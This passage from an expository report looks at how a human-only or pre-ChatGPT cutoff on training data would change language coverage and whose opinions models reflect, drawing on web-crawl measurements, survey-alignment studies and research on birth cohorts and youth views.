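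Dutch would fare better even with equally strict dating. It would keep its 29 gigabytes in CC100, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for Oromo, and it also has dedicated collections such as Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The cutoff matters for all three languages, but far less than how much text each had to begin with.

### How much of the web contains AI text

The effect of a human-only rule on the language mix depends on where the AI text is. Visokay and colleagues have measured this most thoroughly, analysing 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 web domains across all 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text.

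Most web domains are small and obscure, so a simple random sample would have contained very few major ones. The researchers ranked domains by PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to them, and divided them into six tiers. From each scan, they took the whole top tier of about 900 domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and a random sample from each other tier. They weighted the results to match the full scan.

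The main difficulty was that AI-text detectors make mistakes. Let f be the fraction of pages a detector flags, S its sensitivity (the fraction of AI pages it catches) and F its false positive rate. If θ is the true fraction of AI pages, then

f = θS + (1 − θ)F, so θ = (f − F) / (S − F).

If a hypothetical detector flags 10% of pages, catches 40% of AI text and wrongly flags 4% of human text, the true share of AI pages is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.40 − 0.04), or about 17%. The uncorrected estimate would be 10%.

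Visokay and colleagues estimated F from 30 scans made before 2022. Because language models had written very little of the web by then, they treated every flag on those pages as a mistake. To check this, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. They estimated S from collections of text known to be AI-written. They then used a statistical model to combine two detectors, an open version of Pangram and, for pages with English, Binoculars. The model allowed the detectors' error rates to vary with language and other features of the page.

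About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for pages only in English, 20.2% for bilingual pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The gap between English-only pages and pages with no English was less than a point in February 2023. The later gap remained almost as large when the researchers compared pages of similar length on similar kinds of sites.

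AI text was least common on the best-connected domains, at 11.6%, and most common in the lowest tier, at 27.5%. That tier includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The figure for .gov and .edu domains was about 6%. A human-only rule would therefore remove a larger share of text from sites where ordinary people publish than from institutional sites.

The 24% figure includes pages that a person wrote and a language model revised, and it counts a page in full even if only part of it is AI text, so it does not mean that machines wrote a quarter of the web. The figure may also be slightly low, because the calculation depends on the two detectors missing different AI texts, and in tests they often missed the same ones.

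The uncertainty in the 17.0% estimate for pages with no English is larger than its interval of 15.4% to 18.4%. More than half of these pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered, so the researchers used one sensitivity for all of them. Their AI examples also came from models from about 2023. The estimate is too high if the detector catches a larger share of AI text on real pages than it did in the tests, and too low if it catches a smaller share.

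### What an AI filter would do to the language mix

The retained-share formula shows the result of a filter that removes every page with AI text and nothing else. The table leaves out pages with no recorded language. Its last row gives the language mix in January 2019, before any likely cutoff.

| | English only | English and another language | No English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages, August 2026 | 36.6% | 25.5% | 38.0% |
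| Pages with AI text | 32.8% | 20.2% | 17.0% |
| Share after a perfect AI filter | 32.2% | 26.6% | 41.3% |
| Share in January 2019 | 39.5% | 24.2% | 36.3% |

A filter that removed all AI text and nothing else would raise the share of pages with no English from about 38% to 41%, because those pages contain less AI text. This contradicts the usual expectation that restrictions favour English. A date cutoff would slightly lower the share and discard everything people wrote after 2022 in any language. Of the 71 scans, 36 came after ChatGPT's release.

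Most of the filter's gain would probably go to languages that already have plenty of text. The filter would also add no pages, since the number of pages without English would still fall by 17%.

Actual detectors miss many AI-written texts, especially outside English. In other languages, Binoculars caught 15.1% of AI texts, the open version of Pangram 36.3% and Pangram 4 70.8%. On a large English test set, the first two each caught about 72%. Visokay and colleagues' figures on how often the two Pangram detectors missed the same English texts imply about 87% for Pangram 4.

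If a developer filtered pages with the open version of Pangram and it never flagged a human page, it would catch 72% of the AI pages in English and 36% of those with no English. About 12% of the pages that passed would still contain AI text in both groups, because the pages with no English started with about half as much AI text but the detector would miss more of it. With Binoculars, about 15% of the remaining pages with no English would contain AI text, compared with 12% of those in English. With Pangram 4, the share would be about 6% in both groups.

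Detectors also flag human writing. On pages from before 2022, the open version of Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These errors were often concentrated on the same sites, so repeated page templates may explain some of them. Bilingual pages are a likely source of writing by people who use more than one language in daily life, but if the same rates held for newer pages, a filter using this detector would cut bilingual pages from about a quarter of the total to about a fifth.

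### Machine text from before ChatGPT

A cutoff avoids these detection errors, but people did not write all of the older text. Websites used automatic translation for years before ChatGPT, and C4's English text includes machine-translated patents. The problem is worse in languages with little original text, because a few large translated sites can make up most of what is available.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took sentences from Common Crawl that software had matched with translations, and counted how many languages each one appeared in. Of 6.4 billion sentences, 57.1% had versions in at least three languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations tended to be, which suggests that machines had produced them. The originals were often short, simple texts of the kind people publish to attract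 advertising.

The 57.1% applies only to a collection of sentences that each had at least one matching translation, which left out most original writing. It does not show that machines had translated more than half of the web, as some readers thought. The more relevant finding is that in languages with few resources, this translated material made up a large part of all the web text available.

Machine translation affects the values expressed in a corpus as well as its grammar. An English article about marriage that software has translated into Somali contains the opinions of its English-speaking author. A developer counting Somali tokens would count it as Somali text, even if no Somali speaker had any part in it. Language shares can therefore overstate how well a corpus represents a language's speakers, and the error is probably largest for languages with few human writers.

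Wikipedia has a similar problem. A program called Lsjbot, written by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, created most of the articles on the Cebuano Wikipedia. Cebuano is a language of the Philippines. Lsjbot filled in templates from databases of species and places, mostly years before ChatGPT. These articles contain few opinions, but they made the Cebuano Wikipedia one of the largest by number of articles.

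Smaller Wikipedia editions have filled up with automatic translations. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic edition. Translation software learns from these pages, so its mistakes can return in later translations. A restriction on value data is meant to prevent this kind of feedback loop. Some of the articles are newer than ChatGPT, but part of the loop was already in place before 2022.

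A small Wikipedia can also influence which other pages a developer keeps. In Dahir's corpus, Somali Wikipedia supplied less than 1% of the raw tokens, but 2,221 of its longer articles served as the standard for good Somali. The filter compared every document's five-letter sequences with those in the articles and dropped the 15% of documents that matched least. There is no evidence that these articles were machine-translated. If many articles in a Wikipedia edition were, the same method would favour pages that read like machine translation and discard some written by native speakers.

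Date information alone cannot show whether a Somali text is a columnist's work or a translated advertisement. An AI-text detector would probably not solve this, because it is designed to recognise the style of language models. Speakers could check the text by reading it, or developers could pay them to write something new.

### The language people use with chatbots

Developers can also train models on people's conversations with chatbots, which many users in Africa and Asia have in English. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, and included only people with at least five conversations.

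In European countries and the Americas, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally lower than the estimated share of people who could speak it. In countries in Africa, Asia and Oceania, it was generally higher. African languages were almost absent.

Daepp and Slaughter suggest that people switch to English when a chatbot works badly in their own language. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, language models averaged 64.6% in the languages of Europe and the Americas and 41.3% in African languages. People rarely used a language with the chatbot unless models scored about 65% in it. Even Arabic, which was below that level, appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

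This explanation is plausible, but there are others. The study compared chatbot users with the whole population, and in countries where most people are offline, early users of AI are likely to be richer, better educated and more fluent in English than the rest of the population. Schoolwork was also the most common use in most countries, particularly poor ones, and many African schools teach in English. The estimates of how many people speak English are rough. Models have become better at many languages since 2024, so more people may now use chatbots in their own language.

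A conversation's language is therefore a poor guide to whose values it contains. A developer who sorted these conversations by language would group a student in Lagos with one in London if both wrote in English. The data might include the Lagos student's views, but the developer would not find them by counting African languages.

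## Surveys of whose opinions models reproduce

To learn which opinions a finished model gives, researchers ask it the questions from a population survey and compare its answers with those of each group that took part. Counts of authors and languages show only whose text could reach the model.

### How the comparison works

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a widely used test of this kind. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The test compares the share of each group that chose an option with the probability that a model would produce that option's letter next. A model with a 60% probability of producing "A" is treated like a group in which 60% of people chose A.

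Most survey options run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers numbered them. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the smallest average number of steps that the answers would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the group's. For a question with N options,

score = 1 − W / (N − 1).

The overall score is the average across questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

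Suppose a question has four options, and 50% of a group choose the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. If a model always gives the second option, 50% of its answers would have to move one step to the first option and 20% one step to the third to match the group. W is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. If the model always gives the fourth option, W is 2.3 and the score is about 0.23.

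A model that chose at random among the four options would score 0.73 in this example, so a fairly high score doesn't require any knowledge of the group. This may explain why ada, the smallest of OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, had a higher score for every ideological and income group than the other eight models that Santurkar and colleagues tested.

### The 2023 results

Each of the 60 groups was closer to overall American opinion than any of the nine models. All the models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attended religious services.

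Some of the nine models were base models, which have only been pretrained, and others had also been tuned on human feedback. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with its later tuned model, text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
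| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Tuning moved the model's answers further from those of every group, but the shift was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, while people in any real group disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

Almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project were 65 or older, which fits the poor match with that age group's opinions. But the base models also matched older people's opinions poorly, so the raters can't be the whole explanation.

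*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and trust, with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and among the furthest were those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The match got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70. The match also correlated with the share of people online (0.69), but it correlated more strongly with a UN index of health, education and income (0.85), so the result doesn't single out internet access as the cause.

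Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a chat model from the AI company Anthropic 2,556 questions. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, even when the questions were in Russian. Naming a country in the prompt changed the answers more, but sometimes towards a stereotype. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave a 74% probability to the response that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians had chosen.

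Researchers often call this pattern a WEIRD skew, because the models' answers are closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

### Whether newer models have the same skew

Later studies have mostly found the same skew. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, found that five OpenAI models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers compared them using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten survey questions into two scores. One score runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality.

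Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on 12 models, including some by Chinese developers. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side.

Models made in China also answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. On 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was a Chinese national, reduced the lean only slightly. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found that a multilingual model matched WEIRD countries best,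 even when they used it in several languages.

The skew also appears when models give advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a test of three recent models on personal dilemmas from ten countries. On average, the models' replies were more individualist than local people's survey answers, with the largest gaps for Nigeria and then India. The replies for Japan were less individualist than the survey answers, because the models followed a traditional stereotype of the country.

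The newest results suggest that models can represent other countries more accurately than they do by default. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested recent versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen on 40 countries. When the prompt asked only about "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position on the map. Guessing the centre of the map every time would have been more accurate, with an average error of 0.40 units. Naming the country reduced the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Claude, GPT and Qwen still placed countries too far towards self-expression, but Gemini did not.

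The models' answers were also out of date for many countries. Daryani and colleagues matched each model's answers to the closest past round of the survey, which was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest round. This measure overstates the lag because there is no later round to match, so random errors can only make a model look out of date. But in the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change. A date cutoff would probably make this worse by removing text that reflects later changes.

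A political lean also persists within the United States. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scores 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans on OpinionQA.

### The amount of text in a language

In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues tested whether models reproduce survey answers less accurately for countries whose languages have little online text. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions in 21 languages, each paired with one country, and told the models to answer as a citizen of that country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. If Kenyans averaged 8 out of 10, an answer of 4 would be an error.

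GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. The logarithm of the number of websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo. The gap between languages was smaller for GPT-4o, partly because it made more errors than GPT-4-turbo in languages with plenty of text.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in websites is associated with the same drop in errors. If the relationship is causal and also holds for the amount of text, a cutoff that removed a fifth of a language's text would raise errors by about a tenth of that amount. In the worst case for Somali, where strict dating keeps 14% of the text, errors would rise by most of that amount.

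The relationship may be weaker than these figures suggest. Kazemi and colleagues probably strengthened the correlation by leaving out Mandarin, which has plenty of text but had a very high error rate. They also define errors more strictly when the average is low, since a one-point difference is an error if the average is 2 but not if it is 8. In the newer test by Daryani and colleagues, four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, most of which have languages with a lot of text. More text also may not help where governments censor the internet, because people may tell an interviewer things they wouldn't post online.

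### Corpus or tuning

A date cutoff on web text changes the pretraining corpus but not the later tuning, so its effect on the skew depends on whether the skew comes from the corpus or the tuning. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 cannot settle this, because the two models differed in more than tuning.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, made a better comparison by testing three open models before and after tuning. They asked each model 59 Pew questions about economics as if interviewing a member of the public, sometimes from a particular group such as Republicans. Another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. Before tuning, an average of 25% to 27% of the models' answers would have had to change to match real people's, compared with 37% to 46% after tuning. Differences between groups in the models' answers were about 70% of their real size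 before tuning and about twice their real size after it.

The tuned models retained information about public opinion. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentages directly, the tuned models were generally more accurate than the base models. Tuning therefore seems to be a major reason why chatbots give a narrow or exaggerated version of a group's views when answering on its behalf. The test covered only American opinion on economics and fairly small models, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

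The skew between countries probably comes more from the corpus than from later tuning. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. The Chinese models lean towards American answers even though different companies tuned them, but some of those companies may have used American chatbots' output. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same ratings still kept value differences from pretraining. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographic groups ranked in much the same order across all the reward models tested. That suggests a shared cause, which could be shared ratings or shared web text.

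Nguyen and Ahmad are more sceptical that the training corpus explains where models fall on the map. They point out that Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text were still on the self-expression side, and that AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, did not clearly move towards Arab countries. This is weak evidence, because AceGPT refused to answer a question about national pride and so had no valid position on the map, and because all the questions were in English. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text from different countries, which none of these studies did.

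*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that BLOOM, a model designed to be multilingual, gave the least WEIRD answers of five models. This fits the corpus explanation, but the models also differed in size and tuning. Matching more of the world's opinions is not always an improvement, since BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights, such as agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

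Limiting training data to text written before ChatGPT's release is unlikely to remove the skew in whose opinions models reproduce. All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested had learned from such text, and even the base models among them poorly matched the opinions of older and very religious Americans.

### Wording, refusals and reasons

A model's answers can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. When Nguyen and Ahmad made their instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral, one model moved 2.4 units on their map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Their map has a larger scale than Daryani and colleagues' version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings.

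For 42% of model-question pairs, answers varied more with wording and random sampling than they did between models, so the test often cannot distinguish one model from another. It can still show a lean that the models share, because models that lean the same way may give similar answers and fail this check only because the spread between them is small.

Models also refuse to answer some survey questions. Llama 3.1 refused to rate abortion or homosexuality in any of 30 versions of the prompt. Attitudes to these subjects differ greatly between countries, so leaving them out removes some of the most informative questions. Forcing a model to choose an option makes the survey less like ordinary use, since people usually ask chatbots for advice or an explanation. Santurkar and colleagues caution that multiple-choice results may not carry over to open conversation.

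Matching a survey average also doesn't show that a model can represent a group's reasons. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a model's restrictive answer was similar to American opinion, but the reasons behind it were very different from those behind Nigerians' answers. Two people might both say divorce is never justifiable, one because of a religious vow and the other because divorced women in her country lose their homes. A survey records the same answer for both, and a model could match it without learning from anything either of them wrote.

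## Evidence from birth cohorts on the missing views of the young

The effect of a date cutoff also depends on when people were born. Everyone aged 18 to 21 in December 2026 was under 18 on 30 November 2022, so a corpus that ends on that date contains nothing they wrote as adults. People who are now 16 or younger were then under 13, the usual minimum age for a social media account, so very little of their public text can predate the cutoff. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that protection under COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, also ends at 13.

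The gap grows by one birth year every year. At t years after the cutoff, people younger than 18 + t have no adult writing from before it, and those younger than 13 + t were too young for most social media at the cutoff.

| Date | Adults with no adult writing before the cutoff | Share of the ages 18 to 29 | Under 13 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 18 to 21 | 4 of 12 | 16 and under |
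| December 2030 | 18 to 25 | 8 of 12 | 20 and under |
| December 2034 | 18 to 29 | 12 of 12 | 24 and under |

Pre-AI data contains little adult writing from people slightly older than this, since someone who is 23 now had been an adult for less than two years at the cutoff. A human-only rule would admit young people's newer text, but the amount could be reduced because age checks bar minors from websites and because young people use AI for writing more than older people do.

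### Whether new generations change a society's values

How much the missing views of the young matter depends partly on how public opinion changes. According to cohort replacement theory, people form their outlook when young and mostly keep it, so public opinion shifts as older people die and younger people reach adulthood. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) traces this theory to the sociologist Karl Mannheim and the demographer Norman Ryder. The rival view is that people update their opinions throughout life as they learn new things.

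Panel studies, which interview the same people several times, can help decide between the two. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 4 in one interview and 2 in the next. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for her third answer is 2. If she has a settled view and her answers vary randomly around it, her earlier answers are equally informative and the best guess is 3. Kiley and Vaisey tested the two patterns on 183 questions from the 2006 to 2014 panels of the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. The results were mixed but fit the settled-view pattern somewhat better.

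These panels were short, which is a weakness. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer-running panels have found changes in attitudes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagreed partly because they asked whether people change, when they should have asked how much. Its later version says the field agrees that most attitudes and values rarely change for long in adulthood, even though people sometimes make large shifts. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) attributes most change in literary culture to new generations of writers replacing older ones.

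If people's views mostly stay settled, a corpus that ends in 2022 will still represent its writers fairly well, but they will make up a shrinking share of the population, and only new text from young people would fix that. If people keep updating their views, the corpus is out of date for every age group, and recent text from a 60-year-old would help as much as recent text from a 20-year-old.

Cohort replacement changes average opinion slowly, however, even on religion in the United States, where the generations differ widely. In Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025), 83% of the oldest adults identified with a religion, compared with 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002. Suppose that each year 2% of the adult population dies and an equal number of people turn 18, and that the two groups differ by the same 28 points. Religious identification would fall by 0.02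 × 28, or about 0.6 points a year, which is a little over two points in the four years since ChatGPT's release. So far, cohort replacement gives developers little reason to worry about the average opinion of all adults. But a model may misrepresent young adults, and the effect on the average will grow if the training cutoff stays where it is.

### Why models can lean young and still miss today's young

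*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of age and model values, seems to contradict the worry that young people's views are missing from training data. It gave 249 World Values Survey questions to six models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral, and found that the models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people.

They asked each question in eight slightly different formats and averaged the answers. They then sorted the questions into 13 subjects, such as religion and security, and the survey's participants into six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over. For each subject, they used a statistical method to reduce the answers to three coordinates that captured most of the differences between groups, and measured how far the model was from each age group. They ranked the groups from 1 for the nearest to 6 for the farthest and fitted a straight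 line,

rᵢ ≈ β + αi,

where i numbers the age groups from youngest to oldest and rᵢ is the rank of group i. A positive α means that the model is closer to the young. If the youngest group is nearest and each older group is farther away than the last, α is 1.

The lean appeared on most subjects in the United States and China, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being. It was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Of the 78 combinations of model and subject, 46 showed a statistically significant trend with age, in either direction, at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a model could be far from every age group and only slightly closer to the youngest. The result is good evidence of a lean in these older models, but we can learn little from it about how well they represent young people.

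More importantly, the comparison leaves out people who are 18 to 21 today, because they were too young when the survey took place between 2017 and 2022. Even the youngest members of the study's 18–24 group are now about 22, and most are older.

The people behind the older web are ageing too. Most Reddit users in 2016 were aged 18 to 29. Those users are now 28 to 39, and by 2036 they will be 38 to 49. Their posts and the pages they recommended will still be in the corpus and will still reflect what they thought in their twenties. A model can therefore be skewed towards people who were young in the 2010s and have almost no data from people who are young now.

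Asking a model to answer as a young person is an unreliable substitute for young people's own views. When Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as someone of a given age and country, its answers came no closer to those of Americans of that age on 8 of the 13 subjects. They did come closer on some individual questions, such as how often people get news from the radio.

### Age, period and cohort

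Whether older text can represent the views of today's young people depends on why those views differ from other people's. An age effect comes from being at a certain stage of life, and each generation experiences it. A period effect comes from events that influence people of all ages at about the same time. A cohort effect comes from being born at a certain time, and it stays with people as they get older. If 20-year-olds think differently only because of their age, text written by 20-year-olds in 2015 would represent the views of 20-year-olds today fairly well.

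The three are hard to separate because

birth year = survey year − age,

so any two of them determine the third, as the sociologist Stephen Vaisey explained in a seminar reported by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023). Each simple comparison holds one of them constant and leaves the other two mixed together.

| Comparison | Held constant | Still mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Different ages in the same year | Period | Age and cohort |
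| The same age in different years | Age | Period and cohort |
| The same birth cohort in different years | Cohort | Age and period |

### Religion

Comparing birth cohorts within one year can easily mislead, as with reports of a religious revival among young Americans. National Catholic Reporter, using Pew Research Center's 2025 data, reported that 41% of adults born between 2003 and 2007 attended services at least monthly, compared with 26% of those born between 1995 and 2002. Pew warns that the younger group included only 154 people. In Pew's much larger survey of 2023–24, the gap was smaller, at 30% to 24%.

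Even the smaller gap is probably an age effect. In 2007, 52% of the youngest adults attended monthly, compared with 49% of people a few years older. By 2014, attendance had fallen in both groups, and the younger group attended significantly less than the older one. Pew suggests that many of the youngest adults still live with their parents and follow the family's customs until they leave.

Comparing people at the same age shows a decline in religion rather than a revival. In Pew's surveys, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds who identified with a religion was 74% in 2007, 63% in 2014 and 56% in 2023–24. Pew switched from telephone interviews to mainly online and paper surveys before 2023–24, but it considers this question one of the best for comparing all three surveys. Some of the fall is not specific to the young, because every birth cohort became less religious over the long decline. Still,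 a model that learned about young adults mainly from text by the 18-to-24-year-olds of 2014 would probably make today's young adults sound somewhat too religious.

### Politics

Political surveys show much faster changes. In spring 2025, the Yale Youth Poll's *The youngest voters are more conservative* reported that voters aged 18 to 21 favoured Republicans by 12 points, while those aged 22 to 29 favoured Democrats by 6. In the younger group, 22% said that transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports, compared with 33% of the older group, and 21% wanted less legal immigration, compared with 11%.

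The party preference that made these voters look like a new, more conservative cohort did not last. In March 2026, 52% of voters aged 18 to 22 planned to vote for Democrats, according to Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026). Most of the people who had been 18 to 21 a year earlier were still in this age range. Men in this age range may be an exception. Political Wire's *The Great Gen Z Dividing Line* (2026) reports that support for Democrats since the previous autumn had fallen by one point among men aged 18 to 22 and risen by 14 points among men aged 23 to 29. These figures are unreliable because the groups are small, and the poll's organisers caution that their sample of 18-to-22-year-olds had too many men for a firm comparison with older voters.

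In the November midterm elections, voters aged 18 to 29 chose Democrats by 73% to 25%, according to early exit polls cited in Deckman's *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (2026). Honest Graft's *The Youth Are Swinging Against the GOP* (2026) puts Kamala Harris's 2024 lead in the same age group at only 11 to 19 points, depending on the source.

Cohort replacement cannot explain most of this swing. The 18-to-29 group spans twelve ages, so only about a sixth of it is replaced in two years. To raise the whole group's margin by even 29 points, the newcomers' margin would have to be 6 × 29 = 174 points higher than that of those who turned 30. The maximum possible difference is 200 points, between a group that votes entirely Republican and one that votes entirely Democratic. Some of the swing may come from differences in who votes in presidential and midterm elections, and much of the rest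 is probably a period effect. *The gender gap in politics is not widening as much as you think* (Petrova, 2026) reports research that likewise found that major national events drive shifts in public opinion more than generational change does.

Comparison with the 2018 midterm gives even less support to the idea of a distinctive new cohort. Deckman notes that voters aged 18 to 29 chose Democrats by 72% to 23% that year, almost exactly as in 2026. Only a third of the birth years in that age range were the same in both elections. A model could therefore have predicted how young Americans would vote in 2026 better from 2018 text than from 2024 text.

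People who vote the same way can hold different opinions, though. Navigator Research's *Blue Wave 2026* (2026) found that Generation Z voters were more progressive than older generations on immigration and foreign policy but less progressive on health care and AI. A model that inferred all of Generation Z voters' opinions from how they vote would get some wrong.

### Gender roles and marriage

In Monitoring the Future, a long-running survey, American school pupils say whether they agree that it usually works best for men to focus on success at work while women look after the family. *Ask them, don't study them* (Higa, 2026) gives figures from an analysis by the psychologist Jean Twenge. Among pupils in the eighth and tenth grades, mostly aged 13 to 16, agreement rose in 2024 to 41% of boys and nearly doubled to 23% of girls. A column in Civil Beat (2026) instead describes the boys' figure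 as steady at 12% before it almost doubled. That description fits the girls' numbers, so it looks like a mix-up.

The survey asks pupils in the same grades each year, so the rise cannot be an age effect. It may not reflect a new outlook either, because agreement climbed from 1991 to a peak around 2013, fell in the late 2010s and returned in 2024 to roughly its earlier level. A model trained on older text could have learned this view from people who were teenagers in 2013, if they wrote about it. One year's data cannot show whether these pupils will keep the view as adults.

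Other answers do not suggest a simple return to tradition. In a think tank's analysis of the same survey, reported by the Washington Times (2026), 67% of twelfth-grade girls questioned after 2020 expected to marry, compared with 72% of boys. Girls had become more pessimistic about marriage since 2010. Expectations of marriage and family fell mainly among pupils who called themselves liberal or moderate or had no political ideology, and changed only slightly among conservatives.

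Together, the surveys give good evidence that young people's answers change, but much weaker evidence that the newest adults have lasting values of their own. The changes go in different directions, so a developer could not reliably infer the missing views by extending older trends.

### Current youth language

Models can also fail young people by misunderstanding what they write. In *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 recent expressions used by Generation Alpha, which they define as people born between 2010 and 2024. None of that generation had turned 13 when ChatGPT was released. Mehta was about to start ninth grade and recruited 24 friends to help collect the phrases, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*.

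The study compared the models with children, parents and professional moderators. Some phrases, such as "let him cook", can encourage or mock someone depending on the context. Mehta and Giunchiglia conclude that human moderators and automated systems often miss harassment and manipulation in this language. The adults' difficulties suggest that knowing the cohort's language matters more than being human. But the researchers chose phrases that were likely to be hard, so the test does not show how often models misread ordinary messages between teenagers.

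Models can reproduce at least some of the style. Schumacher and colleagues had middle-school pupils play a chat game against bots that ran on GPT-4o mini and imitated individual players. One pupil was alarmed when a bot used "no cap", meaning "no lie", because the players had never taught it the phrase. The pupils still cast 79.3% of their votes correctly on the first day and 86.7% on the second, but as they improved they relied less on language and asked about things the bot had no access to, such as the colour of the wall. The study was small, and "no cap" was common well before ChatGPT, so the result does not show that models can use slang that appears after their training data ends.

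Understanding a phrase is also different from knowing how much it hurts. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), young people judged whether remarks were toxic to them. The older ones were more likely to say so, girls and young women tended to rate the risk as higher, and remarks from family members could seem especially harmful. The study found that advanced language models have potential for detecting such remarks, so better examples may partly solve the problem. But these judgements are themselves data about values, and a developer who collected them only from adults would have to guess what young people find hurtful.

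## Polls and training experiments on moral views about AI

Few people had held a long conversation with an AI system before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Training data from before that release therefore includes plenty of text about AI, but very little by people who used it every day. People had already asked the main moral questions, such as whether an AI system could have moral status (meaning that its interests would matter for their own sake), who is responsible for what an AI does, whether AI companions are acceptable, and whether companies should slow AI development.

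### Text about AI from before ChatGPT

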